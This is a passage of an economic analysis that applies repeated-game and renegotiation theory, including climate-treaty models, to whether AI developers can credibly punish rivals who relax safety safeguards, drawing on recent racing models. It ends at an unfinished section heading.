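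This changes if B can undo its lapse but A cannot undo its response. Suppose A is about to publish weights, which would leave it at 0.5 for good, and B would then match it. Each would earn 1 per period instead of 2, so both would rather settle before A acts. Once A has acted, they have nothing left to negotiate, so the threat works only if A acts before the two can negotiate. If A has wrongly concluded that B lapsed, the mistake is permanent.

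### Developers that would rather not relax

The view assumes that developers want to relax their safeguards once a rival has done so. But a developer also suffers if its own model causes a catastrophe, and a developer with enough to lose would not want to relax them.

Return to the example in which each unguarded model has an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe. Let A's safeguards cost it 1, and let L be what A itself would lose in the catastrophe. The safeguards are worth 0.8L to A if B has kept its own, and 0.16L if B has not. A's choice then depends on L:

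| A's own loss in a catastrophe | If B keeps its safeguards | If B drops them |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.25 | A drops its own | A drops its own |
| Between 1.25 and 6.25 | A keeps its own | A drops its own |
| Above 6.25 | A keeps its own | A keeps its own |

The view fits a developer in the top row, which relaxes its safeguards without any wish to deter, and which only a threat could make restore and keep them. In the bottom row, the clause would not deter a rival that understood A's interests, because the rival would know that A would not use it.

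The view is only half right in the middle row. A relaxes its safeguards after a lapse without needing a threat, but it would also willingly restore them if it were sure that B was doing the same. If B is in the same position, the two need reliable information about each other and no punishment. How many developers fall into this row depends on the marginal-risk argument. If the chance of catastrophe is 10% per model instead of 80%, the row shrinks to values of L between 10 and about 11.1, and nearly every developer either relaxes or holds firm whatever the other does. Competitive pressure also matters. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of AI firms, racing is the only equilibrium under some conditions.

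It is hard to tell which row a real company belongs in. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, and that it has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges the record more mixed, saying that some choices hurt the company in the short term and others put business first.

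A good reputation can make safeguards easier to keep. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. A developer that stayed careful after a rival's lapse might win staff and customers from it. Investors may also be more patient than the view supposes. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after it announced the training delay (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). One morning's price is weak evidence, especially for a company that had been listed for less than two weeks, but it gives no sign that shareholders punished the delay.

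Legal liability has a similar effect, up to a point. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with every safety law. Both he and Mowshowitz think liability alone is not enough. A company can't pay out more than it is worth, and the worst catastrophes would cost far more than that. Liability based on reasonable care may also weaken just as A is deciding whether to relax, because if courts judge care partly by what other developers do, B's lapse would lower the standard for A.

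## What two AI firms would want after a lapse

The argument that threats to relax safeguards are empty assumes that, after a lapse, both developers would rather restore restraint than relax together. The base model builds in this assumption. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) instead derives two AI firms' preferences from the growth of their profits and the risk of a disaster that would end them. The firms may prefer to restore restraint or to keep racing, depending on the size of the risk and how far the lapse has gone.

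The two firms choose only how fast to develop AI, so a lapse means going faster than agreed. That is more like shortening tests and releasing early than weakening a misuse filter.

### Speed, safety and profit

At every moment, each firm picks a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and it can change speed without penalty. Its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of alignment research and of the institutions that deal with AI, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

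There is no risk of disaster while neither firm's capability is above the threshold. Once the leading firm's capability is above it, a disaster can happen at any moment, at a rate (the hazard) that may rise with how far above the threshold the leader is. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. The risk depends only on the leader's capability, and it continues if the leader pauses above the threshold, because its existing models are still more capable than anyone can make safe.

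Until a disaster, firm i earns profit at the rate

e^(αA_i − βA_j)

where A_i is its own capability and A_j its rival's. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both earn more when they advance together. Each discounts future profit at rate r.

Fudenberg and Koh work through an example with α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2. Suppose both firms start level, exactly on the threshold. If both pace, they develop at speed g and stay on the threshold, so their profits grow at 0.5 without risk. Pacing forever is then worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4 to each firm, measured in multiples of its current rate of profit. If both race, their profits grow at 1, but they face a risk that rises as they leave the threshold behind. This risk lowers the value of racing as much as a constant hazard of 0.9 would, which is called the effective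 hazard. Racing is therefore worth 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9), or about 0.345.

Both firms would therefore gain about 16% by cancelling a race and returning to pacing. The gain is small even though an endless race in this model is certain to end in disaster. This is because a firm with a discount rate of 3 puts little weight on profits it would lose later, and the model leaves out everyone else's losses. So two firms may agree that a race is worse for them but feel little urgency to stop it.

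What the firms can sustain depends on how the effective hazard compares with two cutoffs. When both slow down from racing to pacing, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β), which is 0.5 in the example, so they prefer pacing if the effective hazard is above that. A leader that slows down alone gives up more, (1 − g)α = 1, because its rival keeps advancing. If the effective hazard is above 1, the leader slows down for a while even against a rival that never does.

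| Effective hazard in the example | What can be an equilibrium | What the firms want if a race starts from the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing | Both prefer the race |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Racing or pacing | Both prefer pacing, but neither wants to slow down alone |
| Above 1 | Pacing | Both prefer pacing, and a leader would slow down even alone |

The renegotiation objection matters only in the middle row. In the top row, a race is not a punishment, so threatening one does not deter anyone. In the bottom row, a threat to race for ever fails even without renegotiation, because a leader would not carry out its part.

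Taken at face value, public statements rule out the top row for some companies. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports an exchange at the World Economic Forum that January. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too, answered "I think so". Amodei agreed, but added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Those answers fit the middle row. Anthropic's decision in November to delay a training run without waiting for its rivals looks more like the bottom row.

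Progress in safety research can also move the firms to a different row. If the hazard is 0.9 at any distance above the threshold, pacing is possible only when g is at least 0.1, and racing stops being an equilibrium when g exceeds 0.55. If the hazard rises with distance, more patient firms can sustain pacing more easily, because they care more about the dangerous later stages of a race.

### The threat of an endless race

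Fudenberg and Koh show how a grim trigger can support pacing. Both firms pace until either one stops, and then both race forever. If the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, racing forever is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives either firm a lower payoff. The threat of an endless race sustains pacing exactly when pacing is worth at least as much as racing.

The paper does not discuss renegotiation, so applying Farrell and Maskin's test to its equilibria is an inference. The test also needs adapting because the firms' positions change, and two firms far above the threshold cannot return to it just by agreeing to. The natural way to adapt it is to compare what a plan prescribes after different histories that lead to the same position.

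In the worked example the hazard rises without limit, so it eventually passes the upper cutoff. A constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold avoids this and gives the same values of 0.345 and 0.4. The calculations below use this constant hazard unless stated otherwise.

Grim trigger then fails because both firms would drop the punishment. Suppose they raced briefly, paused until the threshold caught up, and now stand level on it again. Because of the earlier departure, the plan requires them to race for ever, which is worth 0.345 to each. If they had reached the same position without a departure, the plan would require them to pace, which is worth 0.4 to each.

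The failure does not depend on the example's numbers. The threat to race works only if the firms value pacing at least as much as racing. If they value pacing more, both want to cancel the race after a lapse, so grim trigger is renegotiation-proof only when they value the two equally.

### A plan that lets the slower firm catch up

Fudenberg and Koh also construct a second equilibrium, the pacing profile, in which the firms don't need to remember who did what. A firm that is behind races until it catches up. The leader plays its best response, which may be to wait. Once level, the firms race if they are below the threshold, pace if they are on it, and pause if they are slightly above it.

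Suppose B starts to race while both firms are at the threshold. A races too as soon as it falls behind, so B never builds a real lead. If B stops after 0.1 units of time, both firms are 0.05 above the threshold. They pause for another 0.1 units while the threshold catches up, and then pace again. B ends up with about 0.351 instead of 0.4. A loses as much, but the two firms have no race left to cancel, because the race ends when B stops racing.

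A races here out of self-interest, much as a developer in the base model relaxes its safeguards once its rival has. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), laboratory players also turned to unsafe choices when they fell behind.

The profile resembles the one-sided penalty when one firm already has a lead. Suppose B is on the threshold and A is 0.1 behind. B paces while A races, and A draws level after 0.2 units of time. From then on, both pace. The first row of the table shows what this is worth, in multiples of each firm's own current profit, and the other rows show two alternatives:

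| Play from now on | B, the leader | A, the follower |
|---|---|---|
| A catches up, then both pace | 0.370 | 0.469 |
| Both pace and B keeps its lead | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Both race for ever | 0.345 | 0.345 |

B would like to move to the second row, but A would be worse off if it agreed. Both firms prefer either of the first two rows to the third.

This penalty has two advantages over the one in the base model. A catches up without going above the threshold, so the public faces no extra risk. B also cannot pay A enough to waive the penalty, whereas the offender in the base model could. B's profit is about 35% higher than A's, so keeping the lead would be worth about 0.041 to B in units of A's profit, but A would lose 0.069 if B kept it.

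Waiting still requires B to trust A, because if A goes on racing after drawing level, B earns 0.3396, less than the 0.3448 from racing at once. B should wait if it sees at least a 17% chance that A will join it in pacing. A lapsed developer that must restore its safeguards first faces the same problem, and in both cases the first mover can go ahead despite considerable doubt that the other will follow.

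### Whether a better plan would tempt them away

Economists call strategies like those in the pacing profile Markov strategies. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole explain in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium I* (2001) that behaviour under these strategies depends on a small number of current variables, not the whole history. Here those variables are the two capabilities and the threshold. The profile prescribes the same play at the same position however the firms got there, so it contains no second continuation that both could prefer and therefore passes the adapted test.

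It passes the weak test almost by definition, though, and so does a plan to race at all times. The strong test, which also compares a plan with other credible plans, is harder to pass. Always racing fails it when the firms are level on the threshold, because each firm would get 0.4 from the pacing profile but 0.345 from racing.

It is less clear that the pacing profile would pass. Fudenberg and Koh prove that under some conditions another equilibrium gives both firms more than pacing does. In that equilibrium the firms take long turns, with one racing while the other waits. Each accepts the wait because its own turn will be so profitable. This works only if a firm's profit grows during its turn faster than discounting and the risk of disaster shrink its value, so r plus the hazard must be below α. In the example r plus the hazard is 3.9 and α is 2, so the proof's construction does not work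 there.

Turn-taking has the same weakness as grim trigger. The firms enforce it by threatening to race forever after any departure, even though both would then rather resume taking turns. Turn-taking is better for them than pacing only if they believe a threat they would want to cancel.

In the example, if two firms are both at the threshold and neither goes above it, joint pacing gives them the largest total profit they can reach, so no safe alternative can give both more than 0.4. Riskier arrangements might do better, though nothing in the example suggests that they do.

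A large lead is a more practical difficulty. If B is on the threshold and more than about 0.29 ahead, it loses so much by waiting for A that it prefers to race. Under the pacing profile, both firms then race forever. Each gets 0.345, although each could get 0.4 if they both paced and left the lead unchanged. Both would want to switch to that plan, but A would be tempted to break it by catching up, and it is an open question whether anything other than another endless race could stop A. The pacing profile therefore works best when the firms are nearly level, and worst after a lapse that has put one of them far ahead.

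### When the rival finds out late

So far each firm has seen the other's progress immediately. Real companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, and outsiders mostly learn how capable a model is when it is released. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag L between developing a model and deploying it. They assume that only deployed models earn profits, create risk and become visible to the rival.

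If B races in secret while A paces, B gains (1 − g)L on A before A finds out. A then races too but never closes the gap. The values below come from the paper's formula with a constant hazard of 0.9. Pacing is worth 0.4 on the same scale.

| Lag L | B's lead when A finds out | Value to B of racing from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.345 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.372 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.389 |
| 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.400 |
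| 1 | 0.5 | 0.410 |

With a lag above 0.61, firms cannot sustain pacing even if they are certain that a race will follow discovery. This figure does not translate directly into months. At a discount rate of 3, a payoff that comes 0.61 units later is worth only 16% as much as one received now, so the firms in the example tolerate a delay that is long by their own standards.

The lag matters only in the middle range of risk. If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, the firms can't sustain pacing at any lag. If it is at or above the upper cutoff, they can sustain it at every lag, because a firm prefers to stay on the threshold even when nobody is watching.

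The lag also changes what the firms would want once the lapse is discovered. By then B may be well above the threshold, and returning to safety means pausing until the threshold catches up, with no growth and with the risk still present. With a constant hazard of 0.9, both firms prefer this pause to an endless race only if B is less than about 0.062 above the threshold. B exceeds that gap after racing for about 0.12 units of time.

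For lags between about 0.12 and 0.61, a firm that raced until its rival found out would have passed the point of no return. The threatened race would then follow and neither firm would want to call it off, so renegotiation does not weaken the threat, for much the same reason as when a developer has published its model weights.

The firms would forgive a shorter lapse, but B would not gain from one. Even if A never responded, B would have to race for about one unit of time before returning to the threshold to come out ahead. Until then, the extra risk of disaster outweighs the extra profit. The firms would not forgive a lapse long enough to benefit B. In the base model, a firm gains from a lapse immediately, so the firms could not sustain restraint if they forgave every lapse.

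Whether the firms would carry out the threat depends on how the risk grows. If it rises steadily with distance, as in the paper's own version of the example, both firms would want to return from as far as about 0.65 above the threshold, so they would cancel the punishment after nearly any lapse. But the rising risk also discourages lapses. A firm that raced for ever against a rival that always paced would earn 0.3998, slightly less than the 0.4 it gets by pacing. The firms would therefore cancel the threat in this version but hardly need it, while in the other version they need the threat and would carry it out. In other cases, firms might need a threat that they would cancel.

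Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance by letting an outside evaluator such as METR track their research from inside the firm. This matters for OpenAI's clause because, without such an evaluator, OpenAI would usually learn of a lapse during development only when the rival released the model.

### Firms that can stop only once

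The model assumes that a firm can pause today and resume tomorrow. In *Racing to Ruin*, written a few weeks earlier, Fudenberg and Koh instead assume that stopping is permanent, because rebuilding a firm's teams and infrastructure would cost too much. The risk comes only from developing the technology, so it disappears once both firms have stopped.

This makes punishment impossible, because a firm that has stopped cannot respond to a rival that carries on. The two therefore have no penalty to renegotiate. When the risk is high enough, each wants to stop if the other does, but neither wants to go first. If each sees immediately when the other stops, no equilibrium goes beyond the point at which a firm would stop even if its rival stood still. At that point, whoever stops first can count on the other to follow.

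Rivalry pushes the latest stopping point further out. In one of the paper's examples, each firm's market share depends on how far ahead it is. With Fudenberg and Koh's figures from the July version, the latest stopping point is about 1.0 if the firms always split the market evenly, and about 3.5 if shares respond to the lead with a sensitivity of 1.

When news of a stop arrives slowly, racing forever becomes an equilibrium again. Distrust has a similar effect. If each firm strongly suspects that the other would never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If the suspicion is moderate, the firms may either stop at once or race to disaster.

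Faster detection does not always help in this setting. It reduces what a firm loses by stopping first, but also what it loses by waiting for proof that the other firm has stopped. At moderate levels of trust, a small improvement in detection can therefore eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop early, and a larger one can restore it. In the model with reversible pauses, faster detection never makes pacing harder to sustain. A developer that doubts whether it could restart after a pause thus has more reason to wait for others than one that can pause with little loss.

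### Choices made once and for all

Other models from 2026 can't show what the firms would want after a lapse, because the firms choose only once. These models still help show how much the firms would gain from restraint and whether one firm's restraint would spread.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and safety lowers the risk of doom. When there are more than a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in an account from UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Firms in that position would all like to call off the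 race, but none gains by dropping out on its own.

In this model, a firm that can credibly commit to caution leads its competitors to slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. That favours the promises in Anthropic's policy over a threat. If rivals do respond this way, a developer that announces conditions under which it would speed up may make them less likely to slow down, unless the announcement also deters them from speeding up.

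*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) suggests that a firm might instead respond to a rival's lapse by delaying its own release. Competition can make firms deploy too early, but it can also make them hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments at no cost. A firm that held back for this reason would not be showing restraint or forgiveness.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives illustrative numbers for the gain from restraint. Three laboratories each choose what share of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable during the "takeoff" period, which runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the laboratories race, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, which Gan takes from a published scenario and treats as the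 upper end of a range. When they follow a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, the period lasts 69 months and the chance falls to 6%.

After discounting, each laboratory's expected payoff is more than three times as large under the common rule as under racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the gain was 16%. Gan's model exaggerates the gain because it leaves out the revenue that laboratories earn along the way, but if the true gain is anywhere near as large, developers would find it very hard to go through with racing as a punishment.

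Even so, Gan finds that a voluntary pledge to keep to the common pace would not hold. Under the common rule, the laboratories accept another month of delay if it lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.25 percentage points. A laboratory deciding alone requires a reduction of 8.3 points, mainly because delay lowers its chance of winning the commercial prize. The White House accord of September 2026 does not change this in the model, because it provides for safety audits but does not limit speed.

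Gan is also less hopeful than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that caution spreads. With three laboratories and the baseline prize, slight restraint by one doesn't change the others' speed, and greater restraint slows them only partly. But each laboratory sets its pace only once, so none can make its future speed depend on what the others have done, and only that could make a pledge of restraint hold.

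## Three or more developers

Between two developers, the one-sided penalty is credible because the only innocent developer profits from it. Suppose a third developer, C, joins A and B, and each developer loses 3 times the average relaxation of the other two. Developer i then earns

u_i = 2 + x_i − 1.5(x_j + x_k)

where j and k are its rivals. Restraint still pays each developer 2, and one that drops all its safeguards still gains 1, but it now takes 1.5 from each of two rivals instead of 3 from one. If C lapses and then restores full safeguards, A and B can respond in several ways:

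| Response, for one period | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep full safeguards | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A and B both relax fully | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1 |
| Only A relaxes, fully | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A relaxes fully and B to 0.5 | 2.25 | 1 | −0.25 |

If A and B both relax fully, all three developers earn less than 2 and would agree to cancel the penalty. If only A relaxes, it earns 3 and would refuse to cancel. The penalty then lowers C's payoff by 1.5, so a single period of it deters a lapse if 1.5δ ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 2/3. Grim trigger would still require only δ ≥ 1/3, so the possibility of renegotiation now makes restraint harder to sustain.

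B also loses 1.5 from the penalty, although it has done nothing wrong, and it must keep full safeguards during the penalty. B could gain 1 by relaxing alongside A, so the plan has to treat doing so as a new lapse.

### Choosing who relaxes

A and B can't avoid this unfairness by sharing the benefit equally. Each unit of relaxation by one of them raises its own payoff by 1 and lowers the other's by 1.5, so punishing C always lowers their combined payoff. If they draw lots after the lapse, each expects (3 + 0.5)/2 = 1.75, compared with 2 from restraint, and all three would rather cancel the penalty before the draw. Taking turns also fails, because at δ = 0.9 A gets 3.45 from relaxing in the first period and standing by in the second, compared with 3.8 from two periods of restraint. So before anyone lapses, the plan has to name the developer that will relax.

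Letting B relax halfway, as in the last row of the table, makes the penalty milder for B and harsher for C, and lowers the required discount factor to about 0.44. But all three would do better if A alone relaxed to 0.5, which would give A 2.5 and the others 1.25 each. At δ = 0.9 they could credibly do this for one period, so the shared penalty passes Farrell and Maskin's weak test but fails the strong one.

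Naming A in advance gives A a reason to accuse C falsely, since A still earns 3 from a penalty for a lapse that never happened. B may deny a real lapse to avoid the penalty. Neither is a reliable witness, which strengthens the case for an independent body to decide whether a lapse has occurred.

With more developers, the number that relax has to be large enough to deter a lapse but small enough that those who relax still earn at least 2. In the base model, extended in the same way, exactly one number meets both conditions:

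| Developers | How many relax | Each of these earns | Everyone else earns | Lowest δ for a one-period penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | −1 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.25 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 2 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.83 |

With four developers, the two that relax earn the same as they would under restraint, so they have no reason to insist on the penalty. A small bribe would persuade them to drop it.

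### How many countries a treaty can hold

Economists have studied this problem most closely in climate treaties, where no world government can force a country to cut its emissions. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) models N identical countries that each cooperate or defect. If z countries cooperate, a defector earns bz and a cooperator earns dz − c. Here c is the cost of cooperating, b is what a defector gains from each country that cooperates, and d is what a cooperator gains.

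Barrett's countries follow a strategy called Getting-Even, under which a country cooperates unless it has defected less often than some other country. After a single lapse, the offender cooperates for a period while all the others defect. Each of the others then earns b, because only one country is cooperating. If they forgave the offender, each would earn dN − c. They carry out the punishment only if b is at least as large, which means

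N ≤ (b + c)/d.

The limit varies greatly with the payoffs. With b = d = 3 and c = 4, at most two countries can sustain full cooperation. With b = 2, d = 3 and c = 10, the maximum is four, and with b = d = 1 and c = 149 it is 150. The limit is high when a country gives up a lot by cooperating relative to what its contribution is worth to the others, so large treaties are sustainable mainly when the total gain from them is small. Barrett counts ozone protection as such a case, because industrial countries gained so much from banning the harmful chemicals that they would have done so without a treaty.

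The three-developer model corresponds to b = d = 1.5 and c = 2.5, which gives a limit of about 2.67 developers, so the model has one developer too many. This matches the second row of the first table, where A and B both relax safeguards though both would prefer not to.

Barrett concludes that no other strategy can do better than Getting-Even, but the plan in which only A relaxes sustains restraint among three developers. The results differ because Barrett asks whether the other countries would do better collectively by forgiving the offender, and A and B together would. In Farrell and Maskin's test, A can block forgiveness alone. Which standard suits AI developers depends on whether B can influence A, for example by paying it.

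Barrett later found a way to include every country by weakening the treaty. Fujita and Takashima (2016) explain in *Literature Review of Repeated Game Analyses on International Environmental Agreements* that this "consensus treaty" requires less than full abatement from each country. The countries that punish a lapse can then gain by doing so, because forgiving it would only restore the weaker treaty.

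With three developers, the consensus plan has all three permanently relax to 0.2 and earn 1.6 each. If C lapses, it restores full safeguards for one period while A and B both relax to 0.6. A and B then earn 1.7 each and C earns 0.2, which deters C at δ = 0.9. Nobody has to choose whether A or B relaxes, and neither suffers as a bystander. The lowest permanent relaxation that works at this discount factor is about 0.11. But the public has to live with permanently weaker safeguards. The plan also fails the strong test, because all three developers would still prefer full restraint backed by a penalty in which only A relaxes.

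The number of firms also matters when they compete on output. *Renegotiation in the repeated Cournot model* (2005) applies a partly symmetric version of the weak test to such markets. It finds that, with linear demand, nine firms are too many to share the monopoly profit equally, however patient they are. As the number of firms grows without limit, the highest price they can sustain falls to the price in the ordinary competitive outcome of the Cournot model.

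### Letting only some members punish

Barrett's treaty can sustain only a limited number of members because it requires every other country to punish one that lapses. *Regional versus global cooperation for climate control* (Asheim, Froyn and colleagues, 2006) instead divides the countries between two regional agreements. If a country lapses, only the other members in its own region stop cutting emissions, for one period, while the other region continues its cuts.

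When b = d, each region can hold more than c/d participants but no more than c/d + 1. In Barrett's example, where b = d = 3 and c = 4, two countries can cooperate in each region, for a total of four, while a single treaty could hold only two. The punishers benefit from the other region's cuts whether they punish or forgive the offender, so by punishing they give up only the cooperation within their own small group.

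Six developers in the base model could use the same rule if they formed two groups of three, perhaps along national lines. If one developer lapsed, the other two members of its group would relax and earn 2.4 each, so the groups would determine in advance who relaxes. But the offender and the three developers in the other group would each fall from 2 to 0.8, and those three would have to accept the loss without responding.

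Froyn and Hovi's 2008 strategy, Penance-m, drops the regions and selects m countries to carry out the punishment. According to Fujita and Takashima, when b = d, m must be more than c/b − 1 and at most c/b. With b = d = 3 and c = 4, one punisher is enough whether the treaty has three members or two hundred. The other countries keep cutting emissions, and all countries can take part without weakening the treaty. The last table applies the same condition to developers.

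Asheim and Holtsmark's *Renegotiation-Proof Climate Agreements with Full Participation* (2009) extends this approach to countries that can choose any level of emissions. It shows that an efficient treaty covering every country can always pass the weak test if the discount factor is high enough. Slow detection makes this harder because it delays the penalty. Countries would have learned of a breach no earlier than two to three years after the Kyoto Protocol's first five-year commitment period ended. With so long a delay, they may be able to sustain only a shallow agreement. AI developers face a similar problem when a rival lapses during development and outsiders find out only at release.

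### Deals among some of the developers

Farrell and Maskin limited their 1989 analysis to two players. They note that all their results extend naturally to three or more, but they "are not convinced" that either of their tests is the right one for those games. The tests cover only changes that every player would agree to, but in a larger game some players could make a deal without the rest. Barrett raises the same worry about treaties, but notes technical problems in applying the standard concept for such deals to an infinitely repeated game.

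The three-developer penalty is an obvious target for renegotiation. When A is about to relax its safeguards to punish C, A stands to gain 1 and B to lose 1.5. If B paid A 1.2 to keep its safeguards, both would be better off, and C would escape punishment without contributing anything. An innocent developer may therefore buy off the penalty for the offender, whereas with two developers only the offender had a reason to do so.

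The plan can block this deal by treating A's failure to relax as a lapse, with C relaxing in the next period at A's expense. At δ = 0.9, A would then give up 1 now and lose 1.35 from the punishment. B would have to pay A at least 2.35 to save itself 1.5, so the deal fails. C, the original offender, is willing to enforce the rule because it earns 3 by doing so.

Ali and Liu (2019) support this with a more general result. They study repeated games in which groups as well as individuals can deviate, but group members can't commit to how they will behave later. If everyone observes everything, conventions based on past conduct can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player more than it could secure alone. Secret payments weaken this result because they let each group guarantee itself a minimum payoff under any convention. This is a reason to worry about private deals between developers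 over computing power or customers, which outsiders might not recognise as payment for leniency.

Some developers might also lapse together. With three developers, a pair gains nothing by relaxing together, since each earns 1.5. With five, each relaxation reduces every other developer's payoff by only 0.75, so each member of the pair earns 2.25. Any group small enough to profit from punishing a developer can also profit from lapsing together.

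Two of the treaty strategies, Regional Penance (for two regions) and Penance-m, respond only when exactly one country lapses, so two countries that lapse together would escape punishment. In the base model, a simple remedy is for two of the other three developers to relax for a period in response. Each member of the lapsing pair then loses 1.5, far more than the 0.25 it gained. But the plan has to specify this response in advance, and with more developers there are more possible groups to cover.

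### Making good a shortfall

A proposal by Heitzig, Lessmann and Zou (2011), in *Self-enforcing strategies to deter free-riding in the climate change mitigation game*, deals with group lapses directly. Their strategy, Linear Compensation, keeps the total contribution constant after a lapse and changes only who provides it. Each player's obligation for the next period is

target + (own shortfall − average shortfall) × factor.

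They illustrate it with three gardeners who share their harvest. Suppose each should tend 10 rows of carrots, but Berta tends only 7. Her shortfall is 3 rows, which is 2 above the average of 1, while the other two have no shortfall and are 1 below the average. These differences are multiplied by a factor of 1.2 and added to the usual 10 rows, so next year Berta owes 12.4 rows and the other two owe 8.8 each. The total is still 30. If all three tend the rows they owe, everyone goes back to 10 the year after.

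If the targets add up to the amount that maximises the players' joint payoff, no other plan can make everyone better off, even during a punishment. The strategy is therefore strongly renegotiation-proof. To deter shortfalls, the factor must be large enough that no individual or group gains from one. If all the players benefit equally from the total, a factor of at least 1/δ is enough (about 1.11 at δ = 0.9). The Kyoto Protocol's penalty would have pushed total cuts above the efficient level, because a country that fell short had to make up 1.3 times the shortfall later while the others' obligations did not fall. Everyone would then have had a reason to renegotiate.

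Linear Compensation is attractive for AI because the punishment does not lower the overall level of safeguards. It is also proportional, so a small mistake leads to a small correction. But Heitzig and colleagues assume that players can contribute more than their target, and in the base model nobody can go beyond full safeguards. Developers would need to set their targets below full safeguards, as in the consensus treaty.

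Suppose all three normally relax to 0.2 and C lapses to 0.65. In this model, a factor of 2/3 is just enough to deter C at δ = 0.9. After the lapse, C restores full safeguards for a period, while A and B each relax to 0.3. A and B each earn 1.85 instead of 1.6, C earns 1.1, and total relaxation is the same as before the lapse. After a larger lapse, C would have to go beyond full safeguards, which the model doesn't allow. The plan also satisfies only the weak test, because all three would gain from a stricter target. Heitzig and colleagues acknowledge this limit for targets that fall short of the optimum.

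Real developers may be able to do more to make up for a lapse than the model suggests. A company that lapsed could spend extra computing power on safety research that benefits everyone, or hold back a release for longer than its rivals do. It is less clear how to compare these contributions. Heitzig and colleagues assume that all players face the same marginal cost, which countries could achieve by trading emission permits. Developers have no similar market for safeguards such as misuse filters and testing time, so they would have to agree on how much of one makes up for a shortfall in the other.

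### Leaders, followers and newcomers

The small number of leading AI developers is an advantage, since the base model needs only one or two of them to relax. But most of the treaty models assume identical countries, and the companies differ greatly. Suppose A is so dominant that when B or C drops all its safeguards, each of the other two developers loses only 0.5. If A lapses and then restores its safeguards, B and C can both relax and earn 2.5 each, so their threat is credible. But A's loss is only 1 and comes one period after its gain, so at δ = 0.9 it is worth less than the gain. B and C therefore can't deter A by threatening to relax for one period. Even if everyone relaxed permanently, A would still earn 2, as much as under restraint.

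Inequality can also limit which coalitions survive. In Weikard, Dellink and van Ierland's *Renegotiations in the Greenhouse*, a 2010 study of climate negotiations among unequal players, only a coalition of China and the United States survives a single round of renegotiation. More frequent renegotiation gives players time to punish defectors and helps larger coalitions in the early stages, but a coalition of all players remains unstable. By analogy, an understanding between the two strongest developers might last even if one covering the whole industry would not.

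If one of four developers never keeps any safeguards, the other three each earn 1 in the base model by keeping theirs, and the outsider earns 3. The three would like to threaten to drop their safeguards unless the outsider joins them, but they would then earn 0, so the outsider need not believe them. If a second developer leaves, the remaining two earn 0 whether they keep their safeguards or not.

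Barrett reaches the same kind of result when countries first decide whether to sign a treaty. Even if every signatory always keeps its word, some countries prefer to stay outside. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer addressed this problem by restricting trade with countries that had not joined. A comparable measure for AI might deny an outsider computing power or customers, which would hurt it without any developer lowering its safeguards. This would probably require help from governments or suppliers.

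Developers that negotiate with each other could promise an outsider future rewards for cooperating, but the outsider may find the promises hard to believe. *Coalitions and Recurrent Negotiation in Multilateral Relational Contracts* (Miller and Watson, 2025) models a group whose members regularly renegotiate among themselves while trying to influence outsiders. Because the outsiders take no part in the talks, the insiders' promises to them last only until the next renegotiation. If the insiders renegotiate every period, they have to reward outsiders with direct payments. So if two leading AI companies promise to restrain themselves next year in return for a smaller company's restraint now, the smaller company should discount that promise.

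Competing firms also differ from states in what they may lawfully discuss, which is partly why Barrett limits the theory to relations between states. If the law allows firms to cooperate, they can sign an enforceable contract. Otherwise, they may be unable to negotiate openly, and the assumption that they act in their collective interest becomes "less compelling". The risk of breaking the law would also make it hard for developers to agree on which of them should relax safeguards.

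Neither OpenAI's clause nor Anthropic's promises address that choice. If several companies adopted clauses like OpenAI's, a lapse by one would entitle all the others to relax at once, the response that A and B would both want to cancel. One newcomer with weak safeguards could also release Anthropic from its promise to match its competitors. If Anthropic then went ahead with less caution, it would harm the rivals that had kept their safeguards as well as the newcomer.

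## Whether people carry out punishments they could cancel

Farrell and Maskin's test predicts that players who can talk after a breach will cancel any punishment that hurts them all, and that cooperation that depends on such a punishment will then collapse. In laboratory experiments, people often canceled the punishment, but cooperation did not always collapse. Price-fixing cartels have likewise been lenient in some cases and imposed discipline in others. Two experiments from 2026 use a race to develop AI, but neither tests what happens when the players can negotiate.

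### A game in which forgiveness should destroy cooperation

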